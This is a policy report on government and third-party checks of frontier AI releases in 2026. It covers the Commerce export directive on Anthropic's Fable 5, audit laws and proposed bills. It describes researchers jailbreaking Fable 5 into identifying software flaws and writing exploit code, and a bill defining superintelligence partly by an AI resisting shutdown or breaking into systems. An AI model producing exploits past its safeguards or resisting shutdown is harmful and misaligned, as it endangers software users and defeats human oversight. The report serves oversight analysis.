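NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI, NIST's testing centre, to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order. The public may therefore have learned less about government tests after the order than before.

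### The unpublished framework of August 2026

A White House official told Axios that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the final version with invited companies. Axios reported that only participating companies would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

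The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many observers had expected to read the framework. The official explained only that the White House does not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework therefore comes from the order that commissioned it. The framework should explain how developers can find out whether a model is covered, how the government will protect models it receives against leaks, theft and misuse by insiders, and how trusted partners will be chosen. In August it was unclear who those partners were, whether they could include foreign governments, or when companies would start using the procedure.

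The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* about what he called a "de facto" licensing system. No public version appears to have followed by early December. (The framework is separate from the accord on companies' internal controls covered in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026.)

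Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Nvidia, whose chief executive favours open models, did attend the August meeting. Secrecy plausibly favours incumbents, because a company that has read the framework can plan a launch around it, while a smaller rival that hasn't must guess whether the government will take an interest in its model.

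### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from launch to return

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 widely and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for access by foreign nationals; Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask Commerce for its criteria and evidence |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sues the government |
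| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that it gave Fable 5 strong safeguards for general use, and gave Mythos 5 fewer because it was for defensive security work by partners in the Glasswing programme. Before launch, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

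The directive arrived at 5:21pm on 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency for export controls, can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

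Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software flaws. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow and the flaws simple. In its own comparison, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic added that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that a rule requiring the recall of any model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

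This objection is strong when judged by marginal risk, the measure in NIST's draft guidance on misuse. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, not what someone might obtain next. The two products share a model, so Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using abilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners. Officials could reasonably have treated a small flaw in those safeguards as a warning of a larger one. It is less clear why that warning required an immediate worldwide restriction instead of a request to fix the problem.

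The members of Congress raised much the same point with Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking whether Commerce had first invited Anthropic to pause or repair the model, whether other models had the same ability, and under what criteria the department would restore access.

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, came closest to giving a public answer when he testified to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of Commerce handled that and pointed to CAISI. He did not describe a threshold that the model had crossed.

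### The conditions of the return

No formal list of conditions for the return appears to be public. In its letter of 30 June, Commerce told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic lists three things that happened before then.

- **A new classifier.** Anthropic trained it to block the technique in the Amazon report, and says it succeeds in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information that is too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.
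- **A government test.** CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed, according to Anthropic, that they were "extraordinarily strong".
- **Promises of cooperation.** Anthropic offered the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a common voluntary standard.

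Anthropic does not call any of these a condition. The 99% figure also covers only one technique, so it is evidence that Anthropic fixed one weakness, but it does not show how many others remain. If CAISI also judged the old safeguards strong, it is unclear what result on 12 June counted as a failure, or how much better the new safeguards had to be.

Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The executive order issued four weeks earlier did not require such approval.

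Anthropic has since proposed grading each jailbreak on four questions, and is developing the method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

1. How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
2. For how many kinds of attack does it work?
3. How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
4. How easily can someone find or obtain it?

The Amazon technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic's comparison is right. Developers and officials could use the scale to argue about the same facts, which they apparently struggled to do in June. The scale isn't yet a criterion for recalls, because the proposal doesn't specify what total score should trigger one. Anthropic commits to an immediate response only for jailbreaks in the most severe class, such as one already devastating power grids or banks.

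### Whether using a model is an export

The legal basis for the directive was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main problems with it.

Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But its letter covered every foreign national and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

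The other problem concerns foreign nationals inside the United States. The rules treat the "release" of technology to them as an export to their home country. A Fable 5 user sends questions and receives answers, but never sees the model's weights or code. BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had decided that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release.

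Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy many of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained of this practice. The essay counters that an engineer can sometimes recover an ordinary program's source code from the finished version, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

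The comparison seems persuasive, though a court could decide that frontier models differ enough to matter. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion Legaltech sued, so its lawsuit may never settle the question.

### The order and the directive as release criteria

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | Export directive on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the test? | National security agencies, with the NSA's director deciding | Commerce, which published no test |
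| Could the developer know it beforehand? | Only as far as agencies share it | No specific limit to consult |
| What evidence would satisfy it? | A benchmark score settles whether a model is covered; there is no public pass mark for safeguards | Unstated; new safeguards and a CAISI test preceded the return |
| What follows if the model fails? | The government seeks early access, which the developer can refuse | A licence for every foreign user |
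| What appeal is there? | The order creates none | A licence application, a plea to Commerce or a lawsuit |

Suppose Larch AI wants to launch a model that meets its own limit of 2 successful attacks in 200. Under the order, Larch can ask whether the model is covered. If the answer is no, Larch may not learn how close the model came to being covered, and so may not know whether a modest upgrade would change the answer.

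The export directive would be even harder to plan for. If a single narrow bypass is enough to fail a model, Larch's model fails even though it meets Larch's limit. If Anthropic is also right that nobody can prevent all jailbreaks, every other frontier model fails too. Officials would then need another basis for choosing which models to restrict, and Commerce has not published one.

The appeals are weak in both cases. Under a general clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The directive came with a route for licence applications, but it was to remain in force until BIS itself revised or withdrew it. A company could sue, as Legion Legaltech did, while its product stayed off the market. (Under proposals for court-ordered halts, a judge would hear the evidence before the halt.)

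Kessler also connected the order to the directive during testimony. When Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that developers who ignore the order's procedure now know that BIS has "tools" for restricting their models. A developer deciding whether to volunteer therefore has to consider what happened to Fable 5.

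Anthropic voluntarily let US officials test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the government still restricted the model three days after release. The formal procedure could not have helped, because the agencies did not finish designing it until August.

### The case for secrecy and discretion

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark's contents. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that classifying them stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just below the threshold without making it less dangerous.

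Discretion lets officials act quickly, including on dangers that no rule anticipated. A working jailbreak can spread within hours, while writing a regulation usually takes months. Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter doesn't necessarily go through the review by other departments that a licence application does. He also doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

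De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, agrees that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle. But she points out that export controls have long had public thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor performance, so companies could work out their obligations. The government kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or capability, with the detailed tests kept secret.

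Her proposal would preserve the main benefit of secrecy, because an attacker learns little from knowing roughly which models the government examines. It would be less exact than the older rules, because a model's hacking ability can't be measured as directly as the length of an encryption key. A limit on training compute would be easy to check, but it would be open to Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

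Secrecy is hardest to justify for the framework itself, because rules on how to apply for a review, how long it takes and who qualifies as a trusted partner reveal no attack methods. Any sensitive details could go in a classified annex.

Discretion also makes it hard to show that officials treat companies alike. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that government influence over early access could enable "weaponization against companies" in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already suing over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. That dispute does not show that Commerce acted out of hostility, and the partial approval within two weeks is some evidence against it. But if Commerce had published a threshold, it could have answered the suspicion by pointing to the test result.

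### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

In July, before the agencies had finished the framework, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, identified gaps in the order. It said that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could also make those systems a target. The order relied on existing budgets, and the service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would need.

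Kessler's remark about BIS's "tools" partly addresses the worry about participation, because a developer that fears export controls is more likely to volunteer. But the threat would not fix a narrow definition or a short review, and it makes the procedure less voluntary than the order's wording suggests. The service suggested that Congress consider how the Anthropic suspension might affect companies' compliance.

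In October the Federation of American Scientists criticised the NSA's double role. It argued that the same director sets the standard and decides whether each model meets it, and that nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch mistakes. A threshold set too high would let dangerous models escape review, and one set too low would delay harmless ones needlessly. The public probably wouldn't notice either mistake until something went wrong.

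Combining the two roles is less worrying when the standard is public. The EU's rules for HIV test kits are public, for example, so an independent laboratory can repeat the experiments and show that an official got a result wrong. Nobody outside the process can do that with a classified benchmark. The NSA's director must consult CISA and White House officials, which provides some check, but they all belong to the same administration.

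The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by the non-profit MITRE, as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and relevant staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

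This would probably catch technical errors, such as a badly built test or a misread score. It would do less to counter pressure from within the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. An assessor that also reported to Congress could disagree with the NSA more safely.

The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or a water company could then see whether it qualified for early access to a model, and object if the government favoured a less suitable applicant. The administration does not appear to have replied to either proposal.

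## How outsiders check a release

The NSA keeps its benchmark classified, so people outside the government have to judge a launch mostly from certificates, audits and published tests. These support very different conclusions. For example, a company can truthfully say outsiders have checked its work even if none of them has tested the model it is selling.

### Three kinds of check

The simplest way to tell outside checks apart is by the sentence each one entitles the checker to write.

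| Check | What the checker can write | Evidence needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System check** | "The organisation has a working system." | Procedures, and records showing that staff use them | Internal documents and interviews |
| **Policy check** | "The organisation followed its policy for this model." | The policy in force at the time, dated test results, and the decision with its reasons | The full, unredacted launch file and the staff who compiled it |
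| **Model check** | "This model meets the criterion." | Test results compared with a limit set beforehand | The exact model and safeguards planned for release, and a version without safeguards if the criterion concerns ability |

Each check can miss what another would find. Suppose Larch AI records 2 successful attacks in 200 attempts, exactly its limit of 1%, but its grading software missed 8 more. A policy checker would find a limit set in advance, a result within it and an executive's signature, and could correctly report that Larch followed its policy. A model checker who repeated the attempts and graded them properly would find a success rate of about 5%, five times the limit.

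Birch AI's weak model would pass a model check, but the result would not apply to Birch's next model. A system check gives some assurance about future models because it covers how the company will handle them.

Whether a model passes a check also depends on whose limit the checker applies, since the same model can fail Larch's limit and meet Hazel AI's. A useful report therefore gives both the test result and the limit, so that a reader who thinks Hazel's limit is too lax can disagree with it without disputing the test.

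### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a company hires a certification body, whose auditors check the company's AI management system against the standard. The certificate states which activities, sites or services the auditors covered. It normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate for its AI management system. Two months earlier, Amazon Web Services had announced a certificate for four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other developers. Neither certificate is a finding about a particular model. Anthropic's came 17 months before Claude Fable 5, so the auditors who granted it could not have examined that model. Later auditors may have looked at some of the work on Fable 5, but they would have been checking whether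 staff followed the management system.

Saparning proposes an alternative, a certificate that would clear a specific deployment. The certificate would identify the deployment and its permitted uses, the version of the rules applied, any conditions and an expiry date. It would also carry a digital fingerprint of the evidence file, so that nobody could alter the file unnoticed. The issuer could revoke the certificate after a serious incident.

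For safety-critical uses, Saparning would also require the worse end of each score's confidence interval to meet the threshold. Larch's 2 successes in 200 would fail such a rule, because the interval extends to about 3.6% and Larch's limit is 1%. The scheme is one researcher's proposal, and some of its scores, such as a rating out of 100 for alignment, would be very hard to measure. But a reviewer can already use its list of contents to see what an ISO certificate leaves out.

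### The audit arrangements of 2026

Lawmakers and companies set up several new kinds of audit in 2026. In each of the four below, the company can choose and pay its own auditor.

| Arrangement | Who picks and pays | What the auditor examines, and against what | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, which must hire an auditor every year | The developer's conduct, against the act's main section and the developer's own framework | Publication with redactions; the attorney general can sue over the underlying breach |
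| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The risks of a system or model, by methods the assessor proposes | No set consequence |
| California AB 1405 | Whoever commissions the audit, usually the company | Internal controls, against the state law that requires them | The auditor suggests fixes to the company |
| White House accord | The developer, which has promised to hire an auditor | The developer's controls, against how it intended them to work | A board committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

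### Illinois: a yearly audit of compliance

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

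The act limits the audit to Section 10, which contains the duties to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, summarise risks from internal use and avoid misleading statements. The auditor does not have to examine compliance with the rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's compliance with the act's obligations.

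The auditor must have experience of working with people who understand frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor's report covers:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, with the developer's reasons and recommended improvements
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
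- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

Auditing a release against the developer's own framework combines a system check with a policy check. If Larch launched a model after recording 12 successes against its limit of 2, the auditor should report a deviation from Larch's framework. Hazel could launch the same model with the same result and get a clean report, because its framework allows 20.

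The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the act. An auditor might argue that these materials include the model itself, but the act doesn't expressly give auditors a right to run tests. Without that right, they would have to rely on the developer's results and could miss a grading error like Larch's. The developer can also make auditors work on its premises and restrict their notes and copies, which protects secrets but makes it harder to document a disputed finding.

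Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. An attorney general deciding whether to sue might therefore not see the most important test figures unless a court orders the developer to hand them over.

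Under the act, a bad audit report does not itself carry a penalty. A developer that breaks its own framework or never hires an auditor can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The act does not stop a developer from launching a model during an audit.

A yearly audit is also slow compared with the pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within 11 weeks of each other. One audit could cover both models and be published months after people started using them. The auditor must judge the developer's overall compliance but need not give a separate verdict on each model, so readers might not learn which release, if any, did not comply.

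### California: rules for the auditors

Two California laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, regulate outside checkers. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems and models (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The law does not require developers to use these organizations, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

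An assessor that wants to be designated proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. It may charge the developer market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency's procedures for suspending an assessor must take account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and poor cybersecurity, among other failings. Designated assessors report every year on their methods and funding, but the law does not require them to publish their findings about any model.

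SB 813 could lead to model checks, since its assessors examine a system's risks as well as its paperwork. But it sets no limit for them to apply. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI, but the enacted text has no such commission. An assessor can therefore choose a demanding or lenient test, subject to whatever criteria the agency adopts.

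The law gives developers a mild reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could cite the audit as evidence of care, and the other side could still argue that it was too weak.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell a "covered AI audit". The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that only tries to break a model's safeguards may not need to register, because it is testing the model rather than the company's compliance.

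AB 1405's rules on independence are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor cannot assess its own work or assign anyone who worked on the audit's subject for the company in the previous 12 months. Staff cannot seek a job with the company during the audit. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules instead. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond.

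The auditor's report must list what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access or evidence. This is valuable because a reader of a favourable report needs to know whether the auditor saw the full test results. But the report goes to the company, and the law itself does not require the company to publish it.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on controlling advanced AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four-layer accord as voluntary.

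1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and tries to ensure that they don't break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The White House AI accord provides mainly for a system check. According to the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If Hazel designed a filter to stop 90% of attacks and it does, the auditor has no reason under the accord to object that 90% is too low.

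The accord also has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Without a single method, two auditors could use different tests and get results that aren't comparable.

CNA reported on 3 December that the companies had since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist. Each company also aims for its board committee to meet by the end of January to review compliance. These deadlines make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but a reviewer should also ask for the standards the auditor is applying.

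In September 2026, Anthropic promised to have **embedded evaluators**, outside assessors who work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match the commitment. These evaluators could see decisions as staff make them, including those on training and internal use, while a yearly auditor would reconstruct them from records. They could carry out all three checks if they had the launch file, the model and a fixed limit to compare it with.

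How much protection outside evaluators provide will depend on who selects and pays them, whether the company can end the arrangement after an unwelcome report, and whether they can publish without its approval. It will also depend on whether a failed test stops a launch or is only reported to the executives who wanted to launch. Working closely with a company's staff for months could make evaluators better informed, but also more reluctant to embarrass their colleagues.

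Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". The accord's auditors should be at work by then, but 2027 will mostly be a year of preparation for the state laws, because Illinois won't require its audits until 2028 and California's registry won't open until 2029.

### Who pays, and what the audit measures

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said at a December 2026 panel that the state's lawmakers were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. Illinois and California ban fees that depend on the result, which removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient. But an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to go easy on the company.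 Publishing the full findings would help because a lenient auditor would risk its reputation, but redactions weaken that pressure.

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, argued on the same panel that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure and against what standard. He suggested drawing on bodies such as ISO. He is right that even an independent auditor can't do much without something definite to measure. But if lawmakers adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard, audits still wouldn't measure a model's safety.

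### What a government-backed test establishes

Outside testers can examine a model's behaviour directly. In autumn 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, published a test called DualChem under a partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge evaluated them. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them.

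Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

These results provide almost no evidence about whether a developer has a working risk-management system. A model might answer because its developer was careless or because the developer deliberately chose to help legitimate chemists. The results also don't show whether a developer followed its policy, unless that policy covers questions like these. A developer that has promised its model will refuse explicit requests for help with weapons can keep that promise even if the model answers an ambiguous question about chemical synthesis.

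DualChem comes closest to supporting a model check because it tests models under the same conditions. It is also large enough, since with 600 independent questions, chance would move a score of 67% by only about 4 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. But the reported results include no pass mark, so no model could fail. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much extra help a novice gets from a model. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

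A developer could turn such a test into a release criterion by adding a limit. For example, Larch might decide not to release a model if, with its safeguards on, it answers more than 5 of 100 questions that experts rated high-risk and low-benefit. The limit would let an outside tester report a clear pass or fail, and Larch could not tune its model to the questions because they are private.

CAISI's test of Claude Fable 5 in June was closer to a model check in another respect, because it examined one product's safeguards. Anthropic briefly reported CAISI's favourable verdict but gave neither a success rate nor a limit. Its report supports the view that the safeguards were good, but does not show that they met a criterion or that Anthropic had followed its own policy.

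### Signs of an untested release

Outsiders with only public documents can look for signs that a company followed a process without testing the release against a limit. The company may have a private limit, so each sign is a reason to ask for one, not proof that none exists.

- The system card gives scores with no limit beside them, as xAI's card for Grok 4.6 did.
- The limit has no date, or the company published it after testing began.
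- The decision depends on a word such as "sufficient" or "acceptable", and the company never describes a result that would have stopped the launch.
- The company names its outside testers but leaves out what they found, how many attempts they made or which safeguards were on.
- A certificate or audit report covers the company or a service, without identifying the version of the model on sale.
- The company has changed the model, its filters or its tools since the tests, and reports no new ones.

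## What future law could fix and what it could leave to standards

An auditor can hold a developer only to a limit that someone has set. Lawmakers who want more than current law provides must decide who sets that limit, and they have roughly four options.

1. The developer must have a risk-management process and publish it.
2. The developer must set its own release criterion and obey it.
3. The law, or a regulator acting under it, sets the criterion.
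4. The developer must get the government's approval before release.

Real bills combine these approaches. The *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, includes a duty to publish, a duty for developers to follow the limits they set themselves, and a test of acceptable risk written into law. It does not require approval before release. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers that, over three years, have revenue above $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI.

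### Requiring a process and publication

Coglianese and Crum make the best case for this design in *Leashes, not guardrails*. Guardrails work when the builders know the road's course, but AI is so varied and changeable that Coglianese and Crum prefer a law that works like a leash, which lets a dog explore while someone holds the other end. Such a law makes developers look for risks and manage them. Developers that look for risks can also find dangers that no rule has listed, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

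The main objection is that a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous model. Coglianese and Crum accept that their approach protects nobody without active human oversight, so it needs regulators with the staff and knowledge to challenge a weak plan.

There is some evidence that planning rules work. In the 1990s, 14 US states had laws that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution but generally didn't set how much they had to cut. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare changes in toxic releases at plants covered by these laws with changes at plants elsewhere. The laws were associated with a fall in releases of roughly 30%, and the covered plants were more likely to change production to create less waste. The effect lasted about six years and then faded, perhaps because plants made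 the cheap improvements first.

Voluntary programmes have a poorer record. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), examined Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code that the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal accident. Member companies improved no faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants that had promised to police themselves on air pollution. The plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they already had a bad record.

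These findings carry over to AI only in part. Bennear could measure releases at thousands of plants every year, but there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and the harms that matter most are rare. A planning law for AI could therefore fail for years without anyone noticing it in the data. The incentives also differ, because a factory that wastes less of a chemical saves money, while a developer that adds a filter usually annoys some customers. I would be surprised by a 30% effect in AI, but the difference between compulsory and voluntary schemes seems more likely to hold, since it depends on whether anyone checks.

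### Making developers obey their own limits

The FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The advantage of this design is that the developer knows its model best and can write a precise test quickly. Once the test is in the framework, breaking it is an offence.

The bill's penalties are stronger than California's. A violation costs up to $1 million, and each day it continues counts as a separate violation. If Larch AI had revenue of $20 billion and kept a model on sale for a year in breach of its framework, it could owe up to $365 million, about 1.8% of revenue. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance.

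However, the developer can choose a lax limit, as Hazel AI did when it allowed 20 successful attacks in 200. The bill would partly remedy this by giving a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, with a review every year. Those requirements could include a measurable pass mark for safeguards, though the bill does not require one and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". The bill also repeats a weakness of SB 53 by giving developers 30 days after they change their frameworks to publish their reasons. Requiring publication before the change takes effect would stop a developer from changing the limit to fit a test result.

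### Writing the limit into law

A limit set in law applies to every developer, and none of them can waive it. It also lets elected officials decide how much risk the public should bear. But such a limit is hard to write, because it must be measurable and also fit models that nobody has built yet.

The FRONTIER Act would treat safeguards as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The bill sets the same minimum size for catastrophic risk as SB 53, but its list of causes also includes a model helping someone with a "cyber weapon".

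This test can be answered in principle, but it requires estimates of harm, which were the weakest part of Larch's calculations. It also becomes more lenient as a model becomes more useful. If a model brought benefits of $20 billion a year, a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion a year. The people who would suffer the disaster may not be the people who enjoy the benefits, and the bill has no separate cap to protect them.

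The bill also attaches few direct consequences to inadequate safeguards. The largest developers must hire a licensed assessor, similar to those under California's SB 813, to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards reach the acceptable level. If they don't, the assessor recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The bill penalises developers that don't reply, but it has no express penalty for those whose safeguards fall short. Regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

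Anthropic's draft federal bill sets a trigger for blocking a model, not a general test of acceptability. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The law firm points out that no AI incident disclosed so far has done damage on that scale. The trigger could still be useful because it concerns what a model might do, and a small breach can be evidence of a larger risk. But the draft sets no minimum probability, so a judge would have to decide whether a 1-in-1,000 chance counts.

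A stricter kind of limit forbids an ability outright. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The Act would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. It defines superintelligence to include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Because no safeguard would make such a model acceptable, regulators would not have to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. Which models the Act covers would depend on how the definition combines these abilities, since several existing models can already speed up AI research to some degree.

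### Requiring approval before release

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a product needs a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments meeting a minimum standard. The model is American drug regulation, which requires a company to run trials and show the results to the Food and Drug Administration. The company cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it.

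When the evidence about a model is unclear, an approval requirement keeps the model off the market, whereas the other designs let it go on sale unless somebody stops it. Approval therefore gives the developer a strong reason to produce good evidence. An agency that sees every application can also compare companies and notice when one tests less thoroughly than its rivals.

Carpenter and Ezell find several places where AI fits this scheme badly.

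- **The product is hard to define.** A drug is a particular compound at a particular dose. A model comes with filters and tools that its developer keeps changing, and an agency would have to say which changes need a new licence.
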